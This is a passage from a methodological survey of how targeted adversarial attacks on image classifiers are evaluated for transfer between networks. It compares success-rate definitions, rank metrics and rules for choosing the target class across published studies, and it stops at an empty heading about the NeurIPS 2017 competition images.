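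The same paper also contains a one-step attack aimed at a random class, but leaves it out of the transfer tables. Kurakin and colleagues used this attack to make training images for a more robust network. They had found that a network trained on ordinary one-step attacks classified 83.2% of such images correctly at a budget of 16, more than the 74.9% it managed on clean photographs. Those attacks use the true label to build each image, and the network had learned to recognise the traces this leaves. Attacks aimed at a random or least-likely class avoid the problem because they don't use the true label. The network trained on random-class images correctly labelled 72.5% of the one-step untargeted images at the same budget, compared with 36.7% for a network without such training. These experiments used the target class to build the images, so there was little reason to check whether any model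 output it.

### A success rate of 0.87 for both kinds of attack

Papers sometimes leave unclear what a success rate counts. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, ran 14 attacks on 20 networks and report mean success rates of 0.8706 for the targeted attacks and 0.8707 for the untargeted ones. They computed both means from images tested on the same network that the attack used, so the means do not measure transfer. They also never define success.

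The figures are very unlikely to measure how often the predicted label matched the target. The mean was close to 0.87 for each attack, including the one-step targeted attack, which in tests by Su and colleagues reached its target less than 3% of the time even on its own source model.

The rates for transferred images are even odder. The one-step attack has a mean success rate of 83% when targeted and 64% when untargeted, and projected gradient descent, an iterative attack, has rates of 75% and 46%. If success means that another network predicts the target label, the one-step attack succeeds far more often than the 0% to 2% that Liu and colleagues measured. If success means any error, it is strange that the targeted versions cause more errors than the untargeted ones, and that the Carlini–Wagner attack fools other networks 93% of the time when the 2018 tests described above put its untargeted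 transfer at 3% to 5%.

The pattern makes more sense if the transferred figures are the share of images that the victim still labels correctly. Untargeted projected gradient descent would then be the strongest attack, leaving only 46% correct, while targeted attacks would do less damage than untargeted ones and Carlini–Wagner images would hardly transfer, all of which agrees with the other studies. This is only a guess from the pattern, though, and it does not explain the 0.87. Until the definition is known, these rates cannot be used as evidence about targeted transfer.

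### Dividing by all images or by those that worked

The 3% and 3.3% in the example correspond to two measures that researchers have defined formally. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, use four measures, all on images that both models label correctly before the attack. Two of them divide by all $N$ images: the error rate, which is $U$ for images from a targeted attack, and the targeted success rate $T$. The other two divide by the images that already succeeded on the source model. The targeted one, which they call the targeted transfer rate, is

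$$C(s \to v) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[f_v(x_i^{adv}) = t_i\big], \qquad S = \{\, i : f_s(x_i^{adv}) = t_i \,\}$$

The conditional untargeted rate is computed only over images that the source model mislabels. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) reports rates over all images in the main text and conditional rates in an appendix.

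The two targeted measures are linked by a simple identity. Let $a = |S|/N$ be the share of images that reach the target on the source model, and let $b$ be the targeted rate on the victim among the images that do not. Then

$$T = a\,C + (1-a)\,b$$

In the example, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0$, so $C = 0.03/0.9 = 3.3\%$. If the attack reaches the target on every source image, $a = 1$ and the two measures are equal, as they are for the single-model attacks of Liu and colleagues. When $b = 0$, the conditional rate is $1/a$ times the rate over all images, so the gap grows as the attack succeeds less often on its source model.

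This factor can be large for the Activation Attack, which Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues introduced in the 2019 paper. The attack changes the photograph until the signals in one internal layer of the source model resemble those for a photograph of the target class, without directly optimizing for the target label. On an ImageNet DenseNet-121, it made the source model err on 98.1% of images but output the target class on only 20.1%, while a momentum iterative attack reached the target on 99.99%. The conditional rate could therefore be up to five times the rate over all images for the Activation Attack, but the two rates are practically the same for the momentum attack.

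Attacks that work through internal layers can also hit the target on the victim after missing it on the source model, which makes $b$ larger than zero. Only the rate over all images includes these hits. If $b$ were larger than $C$, the conditional rate would be lower than the rate over all images.

### Which of the two to report

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) argues for the conditional rate, which counts only cases where both models label the clean image correctly and the attack reaches the target on the source model. It contrasts this with a joint probability, the chance that these conditions hold and the victim also outputs the target. The joint probability also depends on the accuracy of the two models and the strength of the attack on its source model, so a change in either alters the result even if transfer stays the same.

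Suppose the attacker had started from random photographs and both models labelled 70% of them correctly. The joint probability would be $0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.033$, or about 2.1%, from the same 30 hits. It would be lower with two less accurate models, although the images would transfer equally well.

The conditional rate can make a poor attack look good. Suppose a second attack reaches the target on the source model for only 200 of the 1,000 images, and the victim outputs the target for 30 of those 200. Its conditional rate is 15%, compared with 3.3% for the first attack, but both attacks produce 30 hits from 1,000 images. The two conditional rates are also computed on different images. The 200 may be the images that are easiest to push towards their targets, and the first attack might do just as well on them.

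Which rate matters depends on how many images the attacker can send. If he can send all 1,000, the attacks are equally useful. If he can send only 20, he will check them on his own model first and can expect about 3 hits from the second attack and fewer than 1 from the first. Inkawhich and colleagues recommend the conditional measures when the attacker has a limited number of attempts. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels, the choice of measure hardly mattered. At a perturbation budget of about 18, the Activation Attack beat the momentum attack by 32.6 percentage points over all images and by 32.5 on the conditional measure.

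The conditional rate is harder to define for an ensemble attack, because an image may reach the target on three source models and miss it on the fourth, as often happened in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. The researcher then has to decide whether the image succeeded on "the source". Requiring success on all four models gives a smaller denominator than requiring it on at least one. A paper can avoid the problem by reporting $T$ and $a$ together, so readers can see how often the attack worked on each source model.

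### Filtering by clean correctness

Evaluators also choose whether to drop photographs that the models already mislabel, and this choice affects the error rate much more than the targeted rate. Without a filter, the victim's ordinary mistakes count towards the error rate, and the DenseNet-121 that Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues used mislabels 25.35% of ImageNet validation photographs. These mistakes add almost nothing to the targeted rate, because a network that mislabels a clean photograph will seldom give it the label that the attacker drew at random.

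Studies also filter images differently. Kurakin and colleagues required only that the source model be right, so their transfer rate may still include ordinary mistakes by the victim. Requiring both models to be right removes these mistakes but makes the image set depend on the pair. The photographs that a VGG and a DenseNet both get right differ from those that a ResNet and a MobileNet both get right, so two cells of one table may rest on different images. Requiring every network in the study to be right, as Liu and colleagues did, gives all pairs the same images, but each added network makes the set easier.

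### Error and target hits can disagree

A targeted attack's error rate and its targeted rate can move in opposite directions, so the choice between them can change more than the scale. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) measured both on the same images in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*. For each pair of models, they took 15,000 validation photographs that both models label correctly and aimed each at five random classes, for a total of 75,000 attacks per pair. They used a budget of 16 and 10 steps.

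Their attacks use small auxiliary classifiers trained on the source model's internal layers. Each classifier uses its layer's activations to estimate the probability that the image belongs to the target class, and the attack raises that probability. One version uses a single layer. Another also lowers the usual loss $-\log p(t \mid x)$ at the source model's output. The strongest version combines five layers with the output. The table gives the error rate and then the targeted rate, in per cent, for images built on DenseNet-121.

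| Attack | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum iterative | 44.6 / 5.5 | 46.2 / 2.3 | 49.6 / 1.3 | 58.5 / 1.0 |
| One layer | 94.8 / 35.3 | 91.8 / 20.4 | 90.6 / 20.6 | 88.4 / 10.7 |
| One layer and output | 93.3 / 65.3 | 88.8 / 37.4 | 87.8 / 32.7 | 85.1 / 16.9 |
| Five layers and output | 95.6 / 77.1 | 92.2 / 50.1 | 92.1 / 48.0 | 88.8 / 24.4 |

In the first row, the two measures rank the victims in opposite orders. MobileNet-v2 makes the most errors but outputs the target class least often, while DenseNet-201, a relative of the source model, makes the fewest errors but outputs the target most often. Using the error rate to find the network most exposed to targeted transfer would therefore give the wrong answer.

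The measures also rank attacks differently. On all four victims, adding the output loss to the one-layer attack lowers the error rate but raises the targeted rate by 6 to 30 percentage points. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues suggest that the one-layer attack may be limited because it does not reliably reach the target on the source model, which is the case where $a$ is small.

The earlier 2020 paper contains a similar reversal. Inkawhich and colleagues compared two variants of the one-layer attack on four pairs of models, with a random target class for each image. The first variant also pushes the image away from the signals typical of its true class, and the second pushes it as far as possible from its own original signals. The first variant caused more errors on all four pairs (85% to 92%, against 79% to 83%), but the second hit the target more often on all four (16% to 31%, against 10%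 to 23%). The results average four random sets of 10,000 images, with standard deviations below 1%, so the reversal is not noise.

### Top-k success and the rank of the target

Scoring by top-5 instead of top-1 makes success harder for an untargeted attack, which must push the true label out of the five highest places, and easier for a targeted attack, which only has to get the target class into them. This is why the least-likely-class transfer rates of Kurakin and colleagues fall from 9–15% to 4–8% under top-5, whereas the targeted rates of Liu and colleagues nearly triple. The chance rate also rises with $k$, so the 9% in the example should be compared with about 0.5% and the 3% with 0.1%.

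*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) reports the rank of the target class after the attack, called the interest class rank, instead of choosing one $k$. Rank 1 means that the victim outputs the target, and rank 1,000 means that it gives every other label a higher score. The paper reports the average rank beside the top-1 targeted success rate. Its ImageNet tests used the 1,000 competition images, including those that the models mislabel, with a perturbation budget of 16 and 200 steps.

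The table shows some of their results for images built on ResNet-50. Each cell gives the target's mean rank, followed by the targeted success rate. They proposed the relative loss, which is the usual loss minus its average over all 1,000 labels. The attack with add-ons uses momentum, random image transformations and smoothed gradients.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
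| Plain iterative, usual loss | 321 / 0.5% | 345 / 0.0% | 607 / 0.0% |
| Plain iterative, relative loss | 161 / 3.9% | 244 / 1.4% | 560 / 0.0% |
| With add-ons, usual loss | 22 / 38.2% | 93 / 10.6% | 246 / 3.4% |
| With add-ons, relative loss | 4.5 / 70.2% | 31 / 27.5% | 157 / 9.3% |

The target's rank is most informative when the success rate is near zero. On Inception v3, both plain attacks have a success rate of 0.0%, but the target ranks 47 places higher on average with the relative loss. This difference is useful to someone developing an attack, though an attacker gains nothing from a target class in 560th place.

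The target's rank also measures how close the failed attacks come. With the add-ons and the usual loss, DenseNet-121 ranks the target first for 38.2% of the images, and the target's mean rank over all images is 22.19. Its mean rank on the other 61.8% is therefore $(22.19 - 0.382)/0.618$, or about 35.

Interpreting a mean rank also requires a baseline. If the target classes were spread evenly through a model's ordering of the labels before the attack, their mean rank would be about 500. The mean on Inception v3 is worse, at 607, so either the targets started unusually low in this model's ordering or the attack pushed them down. The ranks on the clean images would show which.

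Zhang and colleagues describe the rank as equivalent to the top-$k$ success rate because one is easy to convert into the other. This holds for a single image, where a rank of 7 means failure at top-5 and success at top-10. It does not hold for the mean rank, which a few images with very poor ranks can dominate. Suppose an attack ranks the target first on 99 of 100 images and last, in 1000th place, on the other. Its mean rank is 10.99, and its top-1 and top-10 success rates are both 99%. An attack that ranks the target 11th on every image has almost the same mean rank, but its top-1 and top-10 rates are both zero.

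Zhang and colleagues' own results include a milder case. With ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 as the source models and with the add-ons, the usual loss and a rival loss both had a success rate of 14.9% on Inception v3, but their mean ranks were 119 and 136, respectively. Reporting success at several values of $k$, which they also recommend, avoids this problem.

The strongest case for the rank comes from untargeted attacks, where the top-1 rate has almost no room left to rise. With the add-ons, attacks using the usual loss fooled DenseNet-121 on 99.3% of images, and attacks using the relative loss fooled it on 99.2%. The true label's mean rank was 221 with the usual loss and 483 with the relative loss, a large difference that doesn't show in the success rates. The argument is weaker for targeted attacks between different models, where top-1 rates are mostly far from 100%.

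### When the models have different labels

All of these measures assume that the victim can output the target class. If its labels differ from the source model's, an exact match may be impossible, and the researcher has to decide what counts as close enough. Liu and colleagues faced this problem with Clarifai and accepted "sea seal" when the target was "sea lion".

Judged closeness has no fixed chance rate, unlike an exact match. How often an answer seems close by accident depends on how broad the service's labels are, how many it returns per image and how generous the judge is. A label such as "animal" or "building" would seem close to many targets. A researcher can estimate the accidental rate by shuffling the target classes among the images and having the same person judge the same answers again. The judge should not know which targets are real. If answers seem close to 18% of the real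 targets and 2% of the shuffled ones, most of the matches are due to the attack. If both figures are near 18%, all the matches could be accidental.

Labels can also be matched before the attack. Where the two label sets overlap, the attacker can choose targets from the shared labels and still require an exact match. For label sets with nothing in common, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, start by building a class correspondence matrix, which links the source model's labels to the victim's. With such a matrix, an attacker can choose one of the victim's labels in advance and count only that label as a success, without needing a judge. A low success rate may then mean either that the images do not transfer or that the matrix links the wrong labels.

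## How the target class is chosen

The measured success rate depends on which wrong label the attacker targets. Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, generated adversarial images on DenseNet-121 with a momentum attack and tested them on ResNet-50. ResNet-50 output the target for 52.78% of the images when the target was the label the model ranked second for the clean photograph, and for 0.22% when it was the label ranked last. Both tests used the same 5,000 photographs, attack and networks.

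### The rules in use

Kurakin and colleagues targeted the least-likely class, $t = \arg\min_k p(k \mid x)$, to avoid errors that only confuse similar breeds. They saw no need to choose a target on MNIST or CIFAR-10, where the ten classes differ so much that any mistake is striking. On ImageNet, they expected a well-trained classifier to give its lowest probability to a class very unlike the true one, so a dog, for example, would be misclassified as an aeroplane.

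The least-likely-class rule needs no human judgement, only one classification of the clean photograph. But it ties the target to the source model. A ResNet and a VGG may rank different labels last for the same photograph, in which case attacks built on them differ in target as well as source. The victim model may also rank the target above last.

Drawing the target uniformly at random from the 999 wrong labels does not depend on any model and gives a chance rate of exactly 1 in 999. If a model classifies the photograph correctly, the wrong labels rank 2nd to 1,000th in its prediction, so a random target has an average rank of 501.

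Liu and colleagues picked their targets by hand, which guarantees that each target is far in meaning from the true class, whereas Kurakin and colleagues only expected this. But picking by hand is practical for 100 photographs and not for 50,000, and another person would have picked other labels.

Researchers who use the competition images can take the target from the dataset. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) used the label that the organisers had specified for each image, and *S⁴ST* (2024) says that each of the same 1,000 images is paired with a target label. Teams that use these labels aim the same photograph at the same target, so the choice of target cannot explain a difference between their results.

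In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) choose the target in three ways. In the average case, the target is a random incorrect label. For the other two, they attack every incorrect label and report the easiest one to reach as the best case and the hardest as the worst case. On ImageNet this would take 999 attacks per image, so they approximate both extremes with 100 random classes. The approximation is loose because the easiest of 100 labels drawn from 999 is on average about the tenth easiest of all ($1000/101 \approx 9.9$), and the sample contains the hardest label only 10% of the time.

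Their best case makes sense for an attacker who holds the model, but it is misleading for transfer, because the attacker cannot know which target worked without seeing the victim model's answers. Suppose each target had an independent 1.6% chance of transferring, the average for single source models in 2016. An attacker who tried 100 targets per photograph and counted only the best would succeed on $1 - 0.984^{100}$, or 80%, of photographs. The true figure would be lower, because some photographs are harder to attack than others whatever the target.

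Zhao and colleagues use the same three names for transfer as Carlini and Wagner but define two of them differently. Their best case counts any wrong label as a success, so it is the untargeted success rate. Their worst case targets the class the model ranks least likely, chosen before the attack, whereas Carlini and Wagner find the hardest class by attacking each wrong one. The two worst cases are the same only if the lowest-ranked class is also the hardest to reach.

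### A few targets for every image

Some attacks need preparation for each target class, so their developers test only a few classes. The feature distribution attack that Inkawhich and colleagues introduced in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* needs a small extra classifier for every combination of source model, layer and class. Probing ten layers of one network for all 1,000 classes would take 10,000 classifiers, so for most tests the researchers drew ten classes at random: grey owl, goose, bulldog, hippo, cannon, fire truck, Model T, parachute, snowmobile and street sign. One variant of the attack also needs a classifier for the true class, so they took the photographs from the same ten classes and aimed each one at the other nine. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, which gives at most 4,500 attacks per pair of models.

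To check that these ten classes were not unusual, they trained classifiers for all 1,000 classes at one layer of DenseNet-121 and one of ResNet-50, and drew a random target class for each photograph. The table gives the targeted success rate of their best variant, averaged over two victim models.

| Source model | Ten classes | 1,000 classes, random target |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 34% | 30.0% |
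| ResNet-50 | 18% | 20.1% |

The conclusion that the results match closely is fair, because the differences are small and go in opposite directions. The momentum attack reached only 1.3% to 2.9% in the 1,000-class test, so the choice of classes could not have changed the ranking of the two attacks.

*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* has a similar restriction for a similar reason. Naseer and colleagues train a separate image-altering network for each target class, using 1,300 photographs of that class. One of their tests copies the ten-class design. In another, called all-source, they push every validation photograph that doesn't already show the target towards it, and repeat this for ten targets. That makes 49,950 photographs per target and 499,500 attacks in all, and they report the average rate over the ten targets. They also run a version with 100 targets.

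They describe the all-source test as the more challenging one. The results for their attack under both designs in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) support this, though the difference is small. On all six pairs formed from VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, the rate was 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points higher with photographs from only ten classes. From VGG-19 to DenseNet-121, for example, it was 48.29% with ten classes and 45.77% with all classes.

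Restricting the targets may affect the measured transfer rate more than restricting the photographs. Zhao and colleagues ran one of their attacks on the same 1,000 images, with ResNet-50 as the source model, once with the labels supplied for the competition and once with ten fixed targets. The rate was higher with the ten targets, rising from 72.5% to 75.9% on DenseNet-121 and from 62.7% to 72.5% on VGG-16. Part of the VGG-16 gap may come from a difference in the network, because they specify batch normalisation only for the ten-target test.

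Using more photographs cannot make up for a small number of targets. If the success rate varies across target classes with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average over $K$ randomly drawn classes has a standard deviation of about $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$, however many photographs each class gets. If $\sigma$ is 15 percentage points, the average over ten classes has a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. Half a million attacks on ten targets can therefore give a precise rate for those ten classes but only a rough estimate for ImageNet as a whole.

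### Moving the target down the list

The most direct test of the choice of target is to pick targets ranked lower and lower in the model's prediction for the clean image while keeping everything else fixed. Zhao and colleagues did this for three losses, using the competition images and a perturbation budget of 16.

Two of the losses differ only in one term. Let $z_k$ be the model's raw score, or logit, for label $k$, before the model turns the scores into probabilities. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, and the logit loss are

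$$L_{CE} = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad L_{logit} = -z_t$$

Their derivatives with respect to the target's score are

$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = -1 + p_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{logit}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

As the source model's probability for the target, $p_t$, approaches 1, the first derivative approaches 0. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is why extra steps do little for an attack with the usual loss, whereas the logit loss keeps raising the target's score. The third loss, Po+Trip, comes from earlier work by other researchers. It makes the gradient grow as the attack proceeds and adds a term that pushes the image away from its original label.

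The table gives the targeted success rate (%) on the victim by the target's rank.

| Target's rank | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| 10th | 76.7 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| 200th | 49.7 | 58.4 | 75.0 |
| 500th | 43.1 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| 800th | 37.0 | 49.1 | 65.1 |
| 1000th | 25.1 | 38.2 | 52.8 |

Every loss does worse as the target moves down the list, but cross-entropy drops 65 points between the 2nd and the 1000th place, while the logit loss drops 31. Cross-entropy is the best loss for second-ranked targets by about six points, which is too much for sampling error on 1,000 images. By the 10th place it is last, though practically level with Po+Trip. From the 200th place down, the logit loss is well ahead, and on the least-likely class it succeeds twice as often as cross-entropy. Testing only second-ranked targets would therefore lead a researcher to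 recommend the wrong loss for almost every other target.

The gradients may explain why cross-entropy does best at the top of the list. For every label $j$ other than the target, $\partial L_{CE}/\partial z_j = p_j$, so an attack with this loss also lowers the scores of the other labels, especially the most probable ones. When the target is the runner-up, its main rival is the true label, and lowering that one score may be enough. The logit loss does not push down the true label's score. This explanation is a conjecture that the experiment does not test. Zhao and colleagues do not name the source and victim models behind these figures in their main text, so the absolute figures are hard to compare with other results, and the differences between ranks and between losses are more useful.

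### The same reversal with other attacks

Gao and colleagues chose targets by rank because they considered random ones too variable. It is easier to make a model mistake a cat for a dog than for an aeroplane, and they wanted every photograph to have an equally difficult target. They took five photographs from each of the 1,000 classes, all classified correctly by the four networks in the study, and ran the attack for 20 steps with a perturbation budget of about 18.

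Gao and colleagues' attacks work on an internal layer of the source model, like the Activation Attack described earlier. The Activation Attack compares the signals for the altered image and a photograph of the target class position by position, so a dog on the left counts as different from a dog on the right. Gao and colleagues' attacks compare statistics that ignore position. The global-wise attack matches the mean and variance of each channel of the layer, and the pair-wise attack matches the average similarity between pairs of feature vectors. Each cell below gives the targeted success rate (%) from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, with the pair-wise attack in its strongest version.

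| Attack | 2nd | 10th | 100th | 500th | 1000th | Random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum iterative | 52.78 | 23.62 | 5.24 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 2.44 |
| Global-wise | 28.38 | 14.38 | 7.60 | 3.78 | 0.78 | 4.22 |
| Pair-wise | 37.98 | 21.10 | 11.20 | 5.12 | 1.74 | 6.08 |

The momentum attack, which uses cross-entropy at the model's output, again works best on the easiest targets and falls behind on the hard ones. It leads the pair-wise attack by 15 points at the 2nd place and by 2.5 at the 10th. The pair-wise attack succeeds twice as often at the 100th place and eight times as often at the 1000th. Gao and colleagues also found the reversal between the 10th and 100th places when they replaced the momentum step in both kinds of attack with each of three alternatives, so it does not depend on the momentum step.

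They don't explain why the momentum attack leads when the target is the 2nd-ranked class, and leave the question to further theoretical work. They also set the result aside, arguing that such an easy target is of little use in practice. This judgement about what attackers want favours their own methods, but the results at the other ranks don't depend on it.

Rank had a much larger effect here than in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. The momentum attack's rate at the 1000th place is 0.4% of its rate at the 2nd, compared with 28% for cross-entropy in their experiment. Both attacks used cross-entropy with momentum, but theirs ran for 300 steps and randomly transformed the image along the way. The comparison is loose because the models may differ too, but it suggests that rank matters less when the attack is stronger.

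When the target is the class ranked 1000th, the momentum attack's success rate is 0.22%, or 11 hits in 5,000, while chance would give about 5. A test on least-likely targets would therefore hardly distinguish this attack's targeted transfer from luck.

### How much random targets vary

Gao and colleagues support their claim that random targets make results fluctuate with a set of curves, one for each attack and pair of models, plotted against the depth of the layer that the attack uses. They give no figure for the size of the fluctuation, but one can work out an upper limit. If a researcher draws a fresh random target for each of $N$ photographs and the average rate is $T$, repeating the draw changes the measured rate with a standard deviation of at most

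$$\sqrt{\frac{T(1-T)}{N}}$$

The momentum attack's rate of 2.44% on 5,000 photographs has a standard error of 0.22 points. This agrees with the measurements by Inkawhich and colleagues, whose rates varied by less than one point between four random sets of 10,000 photographs. With 100 photographs, the standard error would be 1.5 points, more than half the rate.

Random targets do not make a large experiment unreliable, but they can make small differences between attacks meaningless. From VGG-19 to Inception v3, the momentum attack scored 0.30% and the pair-wise attack 0.28%, which is 15 hits against 14. The pair-wise attack had the higher rate on nine of the twelve pairs of models. The momentum attack had the higher rate on the three with VGG-19 as the source, but those results are based on at most 58 hits per attack.

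A better objection to the random rate is that it averages over very different cases. In the table above, the momentum attack's random rate of 2.44% is nearly three times its rate at the 500th place, although a random target has an average rank of 501. A few highly ranked targets raise the average. If the rate never rises as the target moves down the list, targets ranked below 500th have a rate of at most 0.88%. These are half of all random targets, so they contribute at most 0.44 of the 2.44 points, and at least 82% of the hits come from targets in the upper half of the list. Two attacks can have the same random rate when one reaches a few easy targets often and the other reaches all targets occasionally.

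Reporting the rate at several ranks shows this difference but takes more computation. Targets of the same rank are still not equally difficult on every photograph. The second-ranked label may have a probability of 40% on an ambiguous photograph and 0.1% on a clear one, where it is harder to reach.

### Random and hardest targets together

Since 2024, some researchers have reported results for both random targets and the hardest targets. In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) used the 1,000 competition images, a budget of 16 and 200 steps, first with random targets and then with the least-likely class, which they call the worst case.

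The attack is based on the observation that different networks use different parts of an image to recognize the same object. When an image was attacked through VGG-16 with "marmoset" as the target, the regions that mattered for that label differed between VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and the attack did not transfer. The method is therefore designed to make every part of the image look like the target. Each step divides the image into 16 blocks, picks nine at random, and makes nine extra images that each contain one of those blocks on a plain background. It then pushes the whole image and the nine extra images towards the target at once.

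The table gives the targeted success rate for images built on ResNet-50, averaged over four victim models: Inception v3, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Swin. Swin is a transformer, a newer type of network that analyses an image as a set of patches.

| Attack | Random target | Least-likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 38.6% | 25.8% |
| Logit loss with the blocks | 49.7% | 36.1% |

Moving from random to least-likely targets cuts the plain attack's rate by a third and the new attack's rate by 27%. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the logit loss's rate fell by about a quarter when the target moved from 500th to 1000th place, so the two studies roughly agree on the size of the effect.

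Zeng and colleagues describe the improvement as even more remarkable for least-likely targets. This is true in relative terms, as the success rate rises by 39.9% of its original value, compared with 28.8% for random targets. In percentage points, the gain is slightly smaller, at 10.3 compared with 11.1. The relative gain is larger mainly because the starting rate is lower, and the same effect can make other methods appear to do best in the hardest test.

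*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) also tests random and most-difficult targets separately. Its random-target results show how much the success rate depends on the victim, even when the target rule stays the same. Against four transformers, the logit attack from ResNet-50 averaged 9.5%, and fine-tuning the images and averaging along the way raised this to 13.8%. The plain logit attack had scored 38.6% against Zeng and colleagues' mix of victims, three of which are older kinds of network.

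### Which labels the victims choose

The labels that victims give when they are wrong help explain the high rates for second-ranked targets. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Pintor and colleagues examined those labels for 289,244 adversarial images that had fooled a second network. They started from 19,025 validation photographs that all seven of their networks, including two transformers, classify correctly. They built the adversarial images with projected gradient descent at a budget of 38 and with the Carlini–Wagner attack.

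The victim's wrong label was among its five highest-scoring labels for the clean photograph in 71.1% of cases, and among its top three in 59.6%. One of the five is the true label, so the 71.1% of errors fell on four of the 999 wrong labels for each photograph. If errors were spread evenly, the figure would be 0.4%. The top-five figure was 71.5% for projected gradient descent and 70.5% for Carlini–Wagner.

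Both attacks push the image towards a chosen class on the source model. The researchers reused the images from their own earlier study and do not explain in this paper how they chose that class. If they often chose highly ranked labels, part of the 71.1% would reflect the attack pushing towards those labels rather than the victim model's own tendencies.

They also measured closeness in meaning. ImageNet's labels come from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, with "beagle" under canines and canines under mammals. An error counts as close if the wrong label is in the same group as the true one. The table gives six of their groups. The third column is the share of errors that would stay in the group if the victim picked uniformly at random from the 999 wrong labels.

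| True label's group | Labels in group | Even spread | Error stays in group | Error in victim's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 12.9% | 84.6% | 75.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 5.8% | 71.4% | 71.3% |
| Felines | 13 | 1.2% | 51.3% | 75.9% |
| Devices | 125 | 12.4% | 33.7% | 68.7% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 0.3% | 15.4% | 62.2% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 63.8% |

Group size does not explain these figures, although errors are more likely to stay within a larger group. ImageNet has nearly as many device classes as canine classes, but a victim model that mislabels a dog predicts another canine 84.6% of the time, while one that mislabels a device predicts another device 33.7% of the time. An untargeted success rate on a set of photographs with many dogs therefore largely measures confusion between breeds.

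### Rank is not meaning

A high-ranked label is not always close in meaning to the true one. For mechanisms, 63.8% of the errors fell in the victim's top five but only 1.6% stayed in the group, so at least 62% were top-five labels from outside the group. One likely reason is that photographs contain more than one object, and a model may give a high score to one in the background.

A low-ranked label can also be close in meaning to the true one. Of the errors on canine images, 84.6% stayed in the group and 75.7% fell in the top five, so at least 8.9% went to another canine label that the victim had ranked sixth or lower. Since there are 129 other canine labels, the 100th-ranked label for a dog photograph could still be a dog breed. An aircraft has only three related labels, so its tenth-ranked label probably belongs to another group. Targets at the same rank can therefore be close in meaning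 to the true label for one photograph and far from it for another.

A researcher can choose a target by meaning, hand-picking a label remote from the true class, or by rank, taking the classifier's 500th label, but neither rule controls the other property. The least-likely class has the lowest rank, and Kurakin and colleagues expect that for a well-trained classifier it is usually also very dissimilar to the true class. The rank experiments by Zhao and Gao and their colleagues therefore show that targeted transfer gets harder as the target's rank falls, but not how much of the difficulty comes from meaning. A researcher could separate the two effects by comparing, for each photograph, close and remote targets at both high and low ranks. None of the experiments described here does this.

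### Does a neighbouring breed count?

The formula for $T$ gives a targeted success the same weight whether the attacker gets the victim to classify a photograph of a sled dog as another breed of sled dog or as an aeroplane.

Researchers study adversarial examples as a security threat, and Ozbulak and colleagues doubt that mistaking one brown dog for another matters as much as misreading a road sign and causing an accident. They consider many of the errors in their data plausible misclassifications. Their concern is untargeted attacks, but it also applies to targets picked from the top of the list. Kurakin and colleagues made a similar judgement when they called confusions between breeds uninteresting, as did Gao and colleagues when they set the second-ranked targets aside.

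One argument for counting close targets in full is that the attacker named the label in advance and got it. The harm depends on how the label is used, and closeness in meaning is a poor guide to that. Signs for 30 and 80 kilometres an hour are close in any hierarchy of words, but confusing them is dangerous. Inkawhich and colleagues point out that a real attacker would probably care only about certain pairs of true and target labels, and those pairs may be close in meaning. A measure that discounted close targets would give less weight to some of the attacks that matter most.

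The case for counting every exact match seems stronger, provided the researcher also reports how often the victim would have given the target label without being pushed towards it. This baseline is about 0.1% for random targets but far higher for second-ranked ones. In the data from Ozbulak and colleagues, 59.6% of errors fell on the second or third label. If the second label received at least half of these, it received at least 29.8% of all errors. A victim that mislabels 80% of the images, the average for untargeted attacks in the 2016 experiments, would then give the second-ranked label to at least 24% of them. Nearly half of the hits in the momentum attack's 52.78% might therefore have occurred without any aim at the second label. This estimate is rough, because the networks, attacks and budgets differ.

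A researcher can measure the baseline by making a second set of adversarial images from the same photographs, either untargeted or aimed at unrelated labels, and counting how often the victim model still outputs the original targets. Subtracting that rate from the targeted success rate estimates how much of the success came from aiming at the target. This works whether the target is a similar breed or a very different class, such as an aeroplane.

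## The NeurIPS 2017 competition images

Zhao, Zhang, Zeng and their colleagues all measured targeted transfer on the same 1,000 photographs. The photographs come from the competition on adversarial attacks and defences that Google Brain ran for the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). The organisers released them as practice material, each with a true label and a target label, and researchers now use them as a standard test set.

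### How the organisers made the set

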